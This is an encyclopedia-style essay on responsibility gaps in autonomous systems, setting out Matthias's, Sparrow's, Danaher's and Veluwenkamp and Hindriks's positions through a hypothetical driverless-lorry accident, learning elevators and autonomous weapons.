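# Responsibility Gaps in Autonomous Systems

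## What a responsibility gap is

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm that seems to call for blame, but no person can fairly be blamed for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow soon raised the same worry about weapons. Writers now apply the term to autonomous systems generally, meaning machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist, partly because "responsible" can mean several things.

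In a hypothetical case, a driverless lorry is travelling at dusk when a woman steps into the road, carrying a wardrobe mirror in front of her. The lorry's cameras pick up the empty road reflected in the mirror, the software classes the way ahead as clear, and the lorry hits her without braking. Her legs were visible below the mirror, and an attentive human driver would probably have stopped. One company wrote the driving software and another built the lorry. A haulage firm runs it, and one of the firm's employees monitors it and a dozen other lorries from a control room. The road authority approved the lorry. The software company tested its product carefully, but nobody there or elsewhere had considered that a mirror might mislead the cameras.

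The accident is the only invented part of this example. *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) reports that Texas drivers already share the road with autonomous lorries, some with no backup driver. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes Aurora's expansion of a commercial service of this kind.

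### Causing, blame, answering and paying

The lorry caused the woman's injuries, and so, indirectly, did the people who built it and sent it out, but this doesn't show that anyone is to blame. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a scientist who is carrying a tube of toxins when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is causally responsible for the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would be blameworthy, meaning that it would be fair to blame her for a wrong. She also has duties that come with her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks. Lauwaert and Oimann call this role responsibility, and they stress that the people who make autonomous systems clearly have duties of care even if there is a responsibility gap. The gap is that there may be no one to blame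 after an accident.

A person can also be answerable for a harm, which means owing others an explanation or justification for it, whether or not they are to blame. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* discusses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener holds that the driver must still answer to the parents, because he caused the death and because anyone who drives has a duty to guard against that sort of harm. The driver might say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control, but he may not dismiss the death as having nothing to do with him. Other philosophers reject this view. David Shoemaker, whom Kiener argues against, ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgment and concludes that a driver whose judgment was sound isn't answerable for the death.

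Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so a court could order the haulage firm to pay the woman's hospital bills without finding that anyone there did wrong. Kiener distinguishes strict liability from answerability. Someone who answers for a harm can escape blame by showing that they took due care, but that evidence makes no difference under strict liability.

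### What blame requires

*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) gives three conditions for blaming someone who has failed to meet an obligation. The person must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They must have had control, meaning that they performed the action or caused its consequence. And they must have known, or should have known, that what they did was wrong or would have unacceptable results.

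Philosophers roughly agree on this much but divide up the conditions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) treats freedom to choose as a separate condition. It also requires more control than merely causing the outcome, since it makes little sense to blame someone who could not have avoided the accident by acting differently. This matters for the lorry because the software company helped to cause the crash, but none of its staff could have steered the lorry once it was on the road. This report uses "control condition" to mean the requirement that a responsible person had enough power over what happened, and leaves open how much is enough.

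The lorry fails the first condition. Engineers call it autonomous because it works without human intervention, but Lauwaert and Oimann point out that the autonomy that matters for blame is the ability to weigh considerations and decide in light of them. They add that there is no point in blaming something that blame cannot affect, and that present machines feel nothing. *No One to Blame* (2026) treats this incapacity as permanent, even with better engineering. Lauwaert and Oimann are less sure. They imagine a scientist who replaces a person's nerve cells one by one with microchips that do the same work, and they think it short-sighted to rule out a machine that could feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain and we don't hold a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

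The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that the knowledge condition raises a separate problem from control. Philosophers disagree about whether a person must be aware that an act is wrong to be blameworthy for it, or only capable of becoming aware. In ordinary practice, it is often enough that the person should have known. In Lauwaert and Oimann's example, a driver runs a red light and causes a crash, unaware that the law forbids it. She is still responsible, because drivers are expected to know the rule.

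*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) shows how much the standard for responsibility can vary. A model based on intention and culpability requires that the person actually knew the relevant facts (the knowledge condition) and made a free and voluntary choice (the control condition). A model based on risk and negligence requires only that the person caused the damage and should have avoided a reasonably foreseeable result. No engineer is to blame for the mirror accident under the first model, since none of them knew of the flaw. The second model leaves the question open, because mirrors are common objects and a critic could say that a careful team would have tested with one.

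Meeting the conditions on the face of it doesn't settle the matter, because blame can still fail in three ways, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks keep apart:

- A justification means that another duty outweighed the one the person broke, as when someone abandons a promise to help a friend move because their mother needs urgent care. They did nothing wrong.
- An excuse leaves the act wrong but clears the person, because of something particular to the situation: dizziness, coercion, or ignorance that was not their own fault.
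- An exemption covers those who lack the capacity for moral control in general, such as young children.

In the mirror case, the lorry has an exemption and the humans have excuses. The engineers did not know about mirrors, the employee in the control room had no warning, and the haulage firm relied on an approved product. But an excuse can fail if it traces back to an earlier choice for which the person is to blame. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he crashes, but he could have decided, while sober, to stay out of the car, so he is indirectly to blame. Similarly, if the chief engineer had signed off the camera tests without reading the results, her ignorance about mirrors would not excuse her either.

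### The definition, and what falls outside it

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent has done, but no human can be blamed for it. They think nothing can meet both conditions, and that the real danger lies in control gaps. A machine has a control gap when its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Saying only that the harm *seems* to call for blame, as in the first sentence above, lets people on both sides describe the same cases without deciding the dispute in advance.

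The second half of the definition is easy to apply to the lorry, at least if the excuses hold, but it is harder to see why blame would be fitting for something a lorry did, as the first half requires. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, reports Johannes Himmelreich's test of whether a human who had done the same thing would be responsible. A human driver who failed to notice a pair of legs under a mirror might well be responsible, so by this test the lorry case looks like a gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this is the wrong comparison, because a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons has more in common with a young child, and nobody supposes there is a responsibility gap when a young child does damage.

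On Da Silva's own account, a gap is a mismatch between how much responsibility our theories allow us to assign and how much we strongly intuit that someone should bear. A gap can therefore be partial. If the control-room employee was slightly inattentive, and closer attention might have slowed the lorry a little, then the employee bears some blame, but perhaps far less than the woman's injuries seem to warrant.

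Both versions exclude plain accidents. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a sober driver who crashes without any negligence, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes. However terrible the result, she is not to blame, and neither is anyone else. Da Silva makes the same point with a storm that destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions. The owner may long for a culprit but cannot reasonably expect one. If the mirror had hidden the woman completely, so that a good human driver would have hit her too, the lorry's collision would also be a plain accident.

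There is also no responsibility gap when someone is to blame but can't be found. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of a person who steps in chewing gum on a city street. Whoever dropped it deserves a telling-off but is long gone. Similarly, suppose that a technician had switched off one of the lorry's sensors to save time, and that the maintenance log was later lost. The woman still couldn't name a wrongdoer, but there would be one. Better records might help investigators solve this kind of problem, but they can't help when nobody did anything wrong.

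Researchers do not agree on what "responsibility gap" means. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes splitting the concept into two parts, one covering the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and the other covering misaligned control. Under that proposal, the missing technician would count as a kind of gap, so the same term can mean nearly opposite things in related papers.

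### Four gaps

Forms of responsibility other than blame can also be missing. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps and traces them to different causes.

The culpability gap is the one described so far. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci picture a car whose human driver relies on an automated system from one firm, digital components from a second and machine learning from a third. Data from many other drivers feed into it, and several public agencies set the rules. In such a network a person can contribute to an avoidable crash and still have a legitimate excuse, because no individual could have predicted it. The firms behind the lorry are in this position. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, that victims will find it harder to get compensation, and that people with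 no proper target for their anger may turn on a scapegoat. They don't think learning machines created the problem, since large bureaucracies have long produced it too.

A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain to others why a system did what it did. Their example is a doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient the reasons for it. After the lorry accident, the woman's family asks the haulage firm why the lorry didn't brake, and the firm doesn't know. An engineer at the software company can say that the program classed the scene as clear road, but perhaps not why it gave the reflection more weight than the legs. Commercial secrecy can make this worse, since a company may not disclose even what it does understand.

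Officials have a more formal duty to explain themselves to a body that can question them, pass judgment and impose consequences. When they can't do so, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a public accountability gap. A legislative committee might ask the road authority why it let the lorry onto the road, and the authority might have little to offer except the developer's own test reports. The gap arises partly because, as public bodies automate, discretion passes from officials who deal with citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and rarely face public scrutiny.

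The active responsibility gap is forward-looking and can exist long before anyone is hurt. It arises when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or recognise it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know that they must use an AI weapon lawfully but have had too little training, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. An engineer at the software company might think that odd obstacles are another team's concern. An employee in the control room might know that a lorry should stop if there is doubt, but also that the manager counts every stop as a delay.

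Da Silva objects to treating these four problems as one, arguing that they have different causes and that solving one may not solve the others. In the lorry case, a perfect record of the software's reasoning would give the family and the committee their explanation, but there might still be nobody to blame. The active gap can even prevent a culpability gap. If the engineer ignored odd obstacles when it was her job to consider them, she should have known better, and the woman can blame her.

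### Stopping, updating and combining

Three features of a system affect whether the people around it meet the conditions for blame, but none of them makes the system a moral agent.

Stoppability is whether someone can halt a system in time to prevent harm, which affects how much control that person has. The control-room employee may have a stop button, but at 90 kilometres an hour the lorry covers 50 metres in two seconds, so the button is little use without an early warning.

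Updatability is whether someone can change a system's behaviour after its release. It matters for control because the software company can send a correction to every lorry it has on the road. It also matters for knowledge because, after the first mirror accident, the company can hardly claim it didn't know about the problem when a second one happens.

A system is composable if it can be combined with other tools, models and agents into a larger system. Composability affects control, because each contributor governs only a part, and knowledge, because nobody may have examined the whole. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how a software agent's behaviour can draw on a standing system prompt, a user's request, text the model itself generates, and output from tools and other agents. This can easily lead to the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding who is responsible when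 many people each contributed to an outcome.

These features take different forms in different machines, partly because different people run them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a system does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully driverless car or lorry has enablers but no operator. It can injure its passengers, as well as people on the road who never agreed to the risk.

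A software agent usually starts with someone's request, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an agent may have no human operator, may keep running after its owner dies, or may have controllers who hide behind shell companies. An agent can lose its user's money or data, and it can harm strangers if other systems have come to depend on it.

Weapons are used within a chain of command, so there is normally an officer who decided to use them. Because they are built to do harm, the question of blame comes up when they harm the wrong people, such as civilians. Even with a chain of command, a weapon can act without its operator's involvement. Lauwaert and Oimann cite a UN panel's report that a Kargu-2 drone in Libya may have hunted down retreating soldiers without a data link to whoever had launched it.

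## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that a machine that keeps learning after its makers sell it can be outside everyone's control, even when it works just as they intended. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. Both papers hold that, for some harms, no one can fairly be blamed, but they give different reasons and so disagree about which machines create the problem.

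### Manuals and machines that learn

Matthias starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. He thinks a person has control only if she knows the facts surrounding her action and is free to choose among alternatives in light of them, so his "control" covers both the knowledge condition and the control condition.

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The manufacturer describes how the machine will behave in normal use, so the operator can predict what it will do. An operator who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the results, as long as the machine behaves as described. If it doesn't, it is flawed, and the manufacturer is responsible. Common knowledge can take the place of a written manual. Everyone knows how candles behave, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the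 manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

Sometimes neither party is responsible. For example, a technician on Earth might be steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is to blame for the loss and that society should bear the cost through taxes or insurance, as it does with other accidents. He accepts some such losses, but worries that learning machines produce more and more of them in areas of life where people have come to depend on the machines.

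Matthias's example is an office tower with elevators that learn from the building's traffic to shorten waiting times. One day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting, at considerable cost. The operator could not have foreseen this from the manual, because the system had changed its own settings after installation. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will approach the best possible average in the long run, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias allows that a manufacturer who hid the risks might be to blame for selling such elevators, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for what the elevators did.

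A missed meeting hardly warrants blame. Another of Matthias's examples fits the definition of a responsibility gap better. A robot dog, sold as a toy, learns that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping around a flat it runs into a small child and injures him. The parents only switched on a toy, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop.

### How programmers lose control

Matthias describes this loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect, explain and correct every instruction, so any error is her own. Expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored rules about motor faults, for example, already weaken this control a little. The programmer may not know the order in which the system will apply the rules, but she can still read them and fix a bad one.

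A neural network has no such list of rules. What it has learned is spread over a large table of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights what it has learned or, worse, failed to learn. The only way to find out what it will do is to test it on inputs. The engineers behind the lorry in the mirror accident would have been unable to tell from the weights that the software could mistake a reflection for an empty road.

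Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, can remove the distinction between training and use. Suppose a week-long conference brings crowds to one floor of the tower. The elevator system has to detect this, start keeping elevators at that floor, and stop doing so when the conference ends. It can only adapt by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works and the designer has to permit them. Tests before installation are also of limited use, because the system keeps changing afterwards. Matthias also discusses genetic programming, in which a process modelled on evolution writes the code instead of the designer.

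Agents remove their makers' last remaining control because they act where their makers can't see them. The maker of a program that roams the internet, or of a missile's targeting system, may learn of a fault only long after anyone could have intervened.

Matthias thinks that having a person check each decision often can't solve the problem, because it is impossible or would defeat the purpose of having the machine. He discusses a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it lean towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse, so some healthy people will get a frightening diagnosis. A pathologist could catch these mistakes, but a clinic that had one wouldn't need the system. In other cases, such as sixteen elevators serving ninety floors, too much happens too quickly for a person to follow.

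### Known error rates

A critic might answer that if engineers can measure how often the elevators fail, the manufacturer does know what to expect on average, and whoever installs them has accepted that some will fail. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" does not rule out errors, so it does not help us decide who is responsible for one.

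This is right about the particular failure. The owner can learn from the figure that some people will wait too long, but not that the executive will be one of them, and she can't use it to get him to his meeting. But this doesn't show that she is blameless for installing the elevators, which is the decision that matters to those who trace blame back to earlier choices. A footnote about elevators can also be brief because little is at stake. If the figure described how often a lorry fails to detect a pedestrian, a company that read it and carried on would have much more to justify.

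Matthias's argument also applies unevenly to present machines. Developers often train a network and fix its weights before releasing it, so it does not keep learning from users as the elevators do. His point about learning in use does not apply to such a network, although his point about unreadable weights still does. If the lorry's software is of this kind, its engineers could have found the fault before release by standing someone with a mirror in front of the lorry, but only if they had thought to test mirrors.

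With software agents, the people we would usually hold responsible are often missing or have only partial control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* extends the argument to these agents on the ground that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. Complete control seems too high a bar, since nobody has it over a horse or a building site either, and we blame people for accidents with both. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* gives a better example: an agent that trades shares without human confirmation, using bank accounts it controls itself. In Matthias's account of ordinary machines, the operator is the first person to hold responsible, but this agent may not have an operator.

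The law partly supports Matthias's view. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that regulators assign responsibility on the assumption that firms can predict risks and take measures against them. Choosing to use a machine doesn't make a firm legally responsible for every failure, because responsibility also depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the firm took. But the paper denies that this leaves regulators unable to hold firms responsible, so it describes a strain on existing rules rather than the unbridgeable gap that Matthias had in mind.

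### Sparrow's three suspects

Sparrow asks us to imagine that a pilotless aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and made clear that they want to surrender. The AI understands the situation and bombs them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome or because the bombing would frighten other troops. There is no targeting error or confusion about orders. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates who might be held responsible for the bombing.

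The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the military that the system might attack the wrong people, the responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway. Sparrow also argues more generally that programmers can't fairly be blamed for what a machine does if it learns from experience and makes its own decisions, because it can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

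The next candidate is the commanding officer, whom armed forces prefer to hold responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells may land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for the autonomous weapons that existed when he was writing. He rejects it for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. Punishing the officer would mean punishing him for the machine's decision.

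As for the machine, Sparrow argues that we can hold something morally responsible only if we can make sense of punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or give it electric shocks, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet this standard. If one did, he adds, sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots, because we would have to mourn its destruction as we do a soldier's death.

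Someone could reject this link between blame and punishment and still conclude that the machine is not responsible. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) bases responsibility on the capacity to make commitments and be the author of one's acts, and argues that language models built on the transformer, their standard design, lack this capacity.

Sparrow concedes that the problem goes away for a time if a human must approve every strike, but he doesn't expect such a rule to last. Air combat may soon require decisions faster than a person can make them, enemies can jam the radio link, and an army whose weapons wait for permission will be at a disadvantage against one whose weapons don't. Approval also means little if the person relies on a machine for the facts. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft because the display shows it as hostile has relied on the program that classified it.

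*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) raises this last worry about agents built on language models. Such an agent can decide when to ask for human input and can interpret much of the information itself, so the human in charge has little real judgment left to exercise. The paper concludes that assigning responsibility becomes much harder, "if not impossible". This argument assumes less than Sparrow's, because it requires only that the officer cannot tell whether the agent has described the target correctly, not that the agent has ends of its own.

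### Child soldiers

Sparrow argues that a machine can be independent enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not independent enough to be guilty itself. This may seem inconsistent, but he answers that child soldiers are already agents of this kind. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions, and the commander who sent him into battle doesn't control them. But the child does not fully understand the moral meaning of killing, so he can't properly be punished either.

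Sparrow describes a range from tools to full moral agents. If a tool contributes to a death, any responsibility belongs to the person who used it. Full moral agents are responsible for their own actions. Beings in the middle of the range, which has no sharp boundaries, have enough of a mind for their actions to be their own, but not enough to be responsible for them. He thinks that robots could easily progress from tools to this middle group, but are unlikely ever to become full moral agents.

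The comparison shows that the two thresholds can differ, but it less clearly shows a gap, since most people would severely blame the commander when a child soldier shoots a villager. Sparrow could reply that they blame the commander for using children, which is a different wrong from the shooting. But he admits in a note that others can share responsibility for the circumstances in which an autonomous agent acts. If so, the officer who launches a robot bomber is not clearly innocent, and all that remains of the gap is the difference between blame for launching it and blame for the massacre. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, as we saw, use young children to argue that there is no gap at all.

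### Unpredictable machines and machines with their own ends

Matthias and Sparrow are often cited together, but their arguments apply to different machines. Matthias argues that a gap arises because nobody can predict what a learning system will do. Sparrow thinks that if a weapon's autonomy amounted only to unpredictability, the officer who deployed it would remain responsible, much like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will go astray. By that standard, Matthias's elevators create no gap, because whoever installed them is in the same position as the artillery officer.

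Sparrow's kind of gap doesn't require much unpredictability. He notes that a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. The gap arises because the child could choose otherwise, and the choice would be the child's, not the commander's. Likewise, a machine with ends of its own could have an excellent record and still leave nobody to blame if it bombed prisoners.

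Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments give different results for the lorry in the mirror accident. Its engineers did not foresee the mistake and could not have found it by reading the software, so Matthias's reasoning partly excuses them. But the lorry hit the woman because it misread a scene while carrying out its task, not because it was pursuing a purpose of its own. That error is much like a shell drifting in the wind, and on Sparrow's reasoning the people who sent the lorry out accepted the risk.

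Sparrow's argument is the harder one to answer if its premise is true, but the premise assumes a lot. He leaves open how autonomous machines are and admits that the sense in which one "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious. Nine years later, in *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) described the argument as controversial and suspected that it depends on a richer idea of autonomy than a weapon needs to find and attack targets unsupervised. He thought that some of the weapons then in development would probably have no agency at all, and that we could see them as carrying out the intentions of whoever launched them. On that view, the officer can be held responsible for what at least those weapons do.

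### Refusing the machines or changing the rules

In 2007 Sparrow concluded that armies should not deploy weapons of this kind. He argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. With a machine in the middle zone, either nobody is responsible, which wrongs the people it kills, or the officer is unfairly blamed for decisions he didn't control. By 2016 he still favoured a ban, but mainly because he thought killing people by robot disrespects them, a reason that applies even if someone is responsible.

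Matthias thinks refusing to use such machines is unrealistic. Planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that an engineer can fully check, and he doesn't believe most citizens would give them up. Since he also thinks it unjust to blame people for what they could not control, he calls for changes in law and moral practice, but he doesn't say what they should be. His Mars example suggests one possibility, sharing the cost of accidents instead of looking for a culprit, but that would do little for parents who want more than money for an injured child.

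The two positions differ partly because they concern different technologies. It is easier to forgo a robot bomber than a cancer test in a place with no pathologist, and one could consistently agree with both positions.

### Welcoming some gaps

Both authors treat the gap as bad, but Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it can sometimes be a benefit. He focuses on tragic choices, in which a person cannot satisfy one moral duty without sacrificing another. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients. Even if she chooses well, she has failed the other patient, and her sense of having failed him doesn't go away.

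Danaher borrows Bernard Williams's explanation of why moral conflicts leave regrets. If I believe I got married on a Friday and then discover it was a Saturday, the first belief disappears. If I want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and choose Aruba, I may go on wishing I had seen New York. Williams thought moral conflicts are like this conflict between desires. Danaher adds that it may not matter whether Williams was right, because people who are merely unsure how to rank two values will have the same regrets.

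People cope with such choices by pretending that there was no real conflict, by taking responsibility and living with the guilt, or by handing the decision to someone else. Danaher sees drawbacks in all three. Self-deception is fragile, and those who accept responsibility may suffer harsh and undeserved blame. Delegation moves the burden to another person, as when social media companies employ moderators to look at traumatic material so that others don't have to. As far as anyone knows, machines feel no distress, so delegating to them could relieve everybody, provided that we don't then look for a human to blame. This is why Danaher thinks the responsibility gap itself has value.

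Danaher limits the claim to tragic choices, and to systems that are reliable and take the competing values into account. He also answers the objection that the person who delegates is still responsible. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who raises this objection, argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher compares the managers to two farmers who can't agree on how to share a field and sensibly ask an arbitrator to decide, so that the decision is no longer theirs.

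The comparison is only partly successful. An arbitrator can explain her ruling, and the farmers can blame her if she took a bribe, but the machine can't explain its decision or be blamed for it. Danaher says that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable, since one that spells out its trade-offs would bring the burden back. That may comfort the managers, but a patient who has lost out will want to know why, and for her the opacity is a moral accountability gap. Firms will also be tempted to call a choice tragic to escape blame for it. Danaher's safeguards are open deliberation before anyone delegates the decision, and social insurance to compensate people for unexpected harm.

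In any case, his argument covers few of the cases that made people worry about responsibility gaps, because most of them did not involve a tragic choice. Braking was clearly better than hitting a pedestrian, and sparing prisoners was clearly better than bombing them.

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, think it is bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, even if they faced no dilemma, feel no guilt and are never found out. Suppose your daughter Anna has been in a fight in which one person attacked wrongfully and the other acted in self-defence. You would hope that Anna wasn't the attacker, even if you knew the truth would never come to light. Now suppose a government must choose between officials and an AI system to decide who gets benefits, and both would wrongly turn away the same number of people. With the AI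 system, the applicants are no worse off, and no official has wronged them. Munch and colleagues count this as a reason to use the system, though one that other reasons may outweigh.

Automation keeps officials from doing wrong, but it also keeps them from doing good by deciding correctly. Munch and colleagues reply with a calculation in which a right decision adds 10 points to the value of an official's life and a wrong one subtracts 10. Officials who are right only four times in ten average (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2 points per decision, which is worse than the zero they would get if a machine decided. But few governments would keep officials with that record. Officials who are right nine times in ten average +8, so automation would make their lives worse. Munch and colleagues also argue that doing wrong matters more than doing right, which is plausible, but at this level of accuracy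 a wrong decision would have to count more than nine times as much as a right one for automation to make officials' lives better.

They admit that doctors might find it paternalistic to lose their work for the sake of their own moral record, but reply that the benefit is still real, though easier to outweigh. The argument is most convincing where the humans are likely to do serious wrong, as in their example of two recruiters who reject black applicants out of racism. Even there, the applicants have a much stronger reason than the recruiters do to want the recruiters removed.

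## The view that people remain responsible

Other philosophers think that people remain responsible for what autonomous systems do, though they disagree about which people and in what sense. Some trace the blame to designers and regulators. Others argue that a gap would do little harm, or that whoever deploys a machine has enough control to be responsible for the results. Kiener thinks that accidents with AI leave too many people responsible.

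Critics often call such views deflationist. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes deflationists as people who trust existing institutions to handle any remaining uncertainty. This description is unfair to those who deny the gap because they think talk of it distracts from a more urgent problem.

### Indirect blame

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that when a machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or someone is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, software developer, manufacturer or regulator. They compare that person to a drunk driver, who is to blame for a crash because he chose to drive.

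The drunk driver both made the earlier mistake and caused the crash, whereas the engineer and the lorry are separate. In their later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that people are often to blame despite this kind of separation. If you sabotage someone's car, you may well be to blame for the accident that follows. They also describe a factory whose safety officers and managers fail to install crucial safety measures, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The people running the machine have an excuse, because the safety measures weren't their job, but the managers have none. A self-driving car has no operators to excuse, and the engineers are directly to blame if they were negligent.

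This view also answers the worry that responsibility gaps would create a loophole, because anyone who sets up a machine in order to escape blame is to blame for setting it up. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that such gaps would let people escape blame by arranging for an organisation to do their wrongdoing, and others have argued that technology companies could use AI in the same way.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that a gap is impossible. If blame is fitting for something a machine did, then there is a reason to blame someone. But there can't be a reason to do the impossible, so there must be someone we can blame. It follows that if there is nobody to blame, blame is not fitting.

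A critic could question the premise about reasons, since a man who has gambled away his rent still seems to have a reason to pay it. Even if the premise is right, someone who believes in gaps can agree that blame isn't fitting when everyone has a good excuse, and say that the problem is how strongly it *seems* fitting. The argument therefore doesn't affect Da Silva's account, on which a gap is a mismatch between theory and strong intuition.

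### Control gaps

For Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, the real problem is that a machine may have less control than it should. To explain how much control is enough, they compare a drunk driver with a sober one who had the sun in her eyes. Only the drunk driver exposed other people to an unacceptable risk. On their view, a machine therefore has a control gap if it poses more risk than is morally acceptable for that kind of agent.

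The standard for a machine can be stricter than the one for a person. We might forgive a driver for a flaw that comes with being human, but not accept a comparable flaw in a lorry if its makers could have removed it. A lorry that crashes less often than the average driver may still have a control gap, and it can have one for years without hurting anybody.

Whoever designs, makes or regulates a machine has what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a duty of moral control, which is a duty to prevent or close such gaps. They describe four ways to do this:

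- **Moral agency.** The machine becomes able to respond to moral reasons itself. This is more realistic for companies and other organisations, which the theory also covers, than for present machines.
- **Meaningful human control.** The people operating a partly autonomous machine understand how it works and how they can influence it, so that they can step in to prevent mistakes. Merely watching it is not enough.
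- **Safety engineering.** Barriers prevent accidents or limit the damage. A building site can have sensors at the entrance to a dangerous area that check for radio tags in workers' helmets, and a backup generator can keep things running after a power cut.
- **Social control.** Rules restrict where and how people may use the machine, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

The first two measures improve the control exercised by the machine, or by the machine and its operators together, and the other two reduce how much control the machine needs. In the mirror accident, the lorry company could have added a radar to check the camera data, and the road authority could have kept the lorry off roads where people walk.

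This approach shifts attention from blame to risk. *Mele's Digital Zygote* considers a pragmatic view on which responsibility depends only on estimating and managing risks in advance. On that view there is no decisive gap, because humans and neural networks merely pose different risks. But we would still blame people after the event, so we might treat machines more leniently than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks partly avoid this problem, since they hold that the people who leave a control gap open are directly to blame for doing so, and indirectly to blame if it leads to an accident.

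### Calling it an accident

The mirror case is harder for Veluwenkamp and Hindriks. An attentive human would probably have stopped, so the lorry seems to have had a control gap. They hold that a control gap in a machine is due to a failure by the people behind it, but the software company tested its product carefully and nobody had thought of mirrors. Perhaps there was a failure that we haven't noticed, or perhaps the risk was acceptable all along and the woman's injuries were an accident. Either answer may be correct, but we have to accept one of them only if we are already convinced that there are no responsibility gaps, because the facts of the case don't settle the matter.

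Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if nobody is to blame for an accident, the risk was within the acceptable range. Their argument comes close to being circular, and would be circular if they also relied on the acceptable risk to show that nobody was to blame.

An independent standard would avoid this circularity. Without one, "accident" may just mean that we couldn't find anyone to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the problem. We can check each of these conditions without taking a view on responsibility gaps. Similarly, a regulator could decide before any lorry goes on the road how often it may miss a pedestrian, and which tests must show that it stays within that limit. If the standard was reasonable and the lorry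 met it, there would be good grounds for calling the collision an accident.

### Too little blame for a death

Suppose instead that an engineer skipped one routine test and the lorry killed a pedestrian as a result. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can say that she is indirectly to blame, but many people will feel that skipping a test is a small fault compared with a death. The philosopher Christian List has pointed out that the total human responsibility for a machine's act may be less than we would assign to a person who did the same thing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge in a note that one could define gaps by degree in this way.

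They reply that List makes an anthropomorphic mistake, and repeat that a machine has more in common with a young child. This weakens the comparison with a human driver, but the pedestrian's family may not be making it. The family may just think a death matters more than a reprimand for a skipped test.

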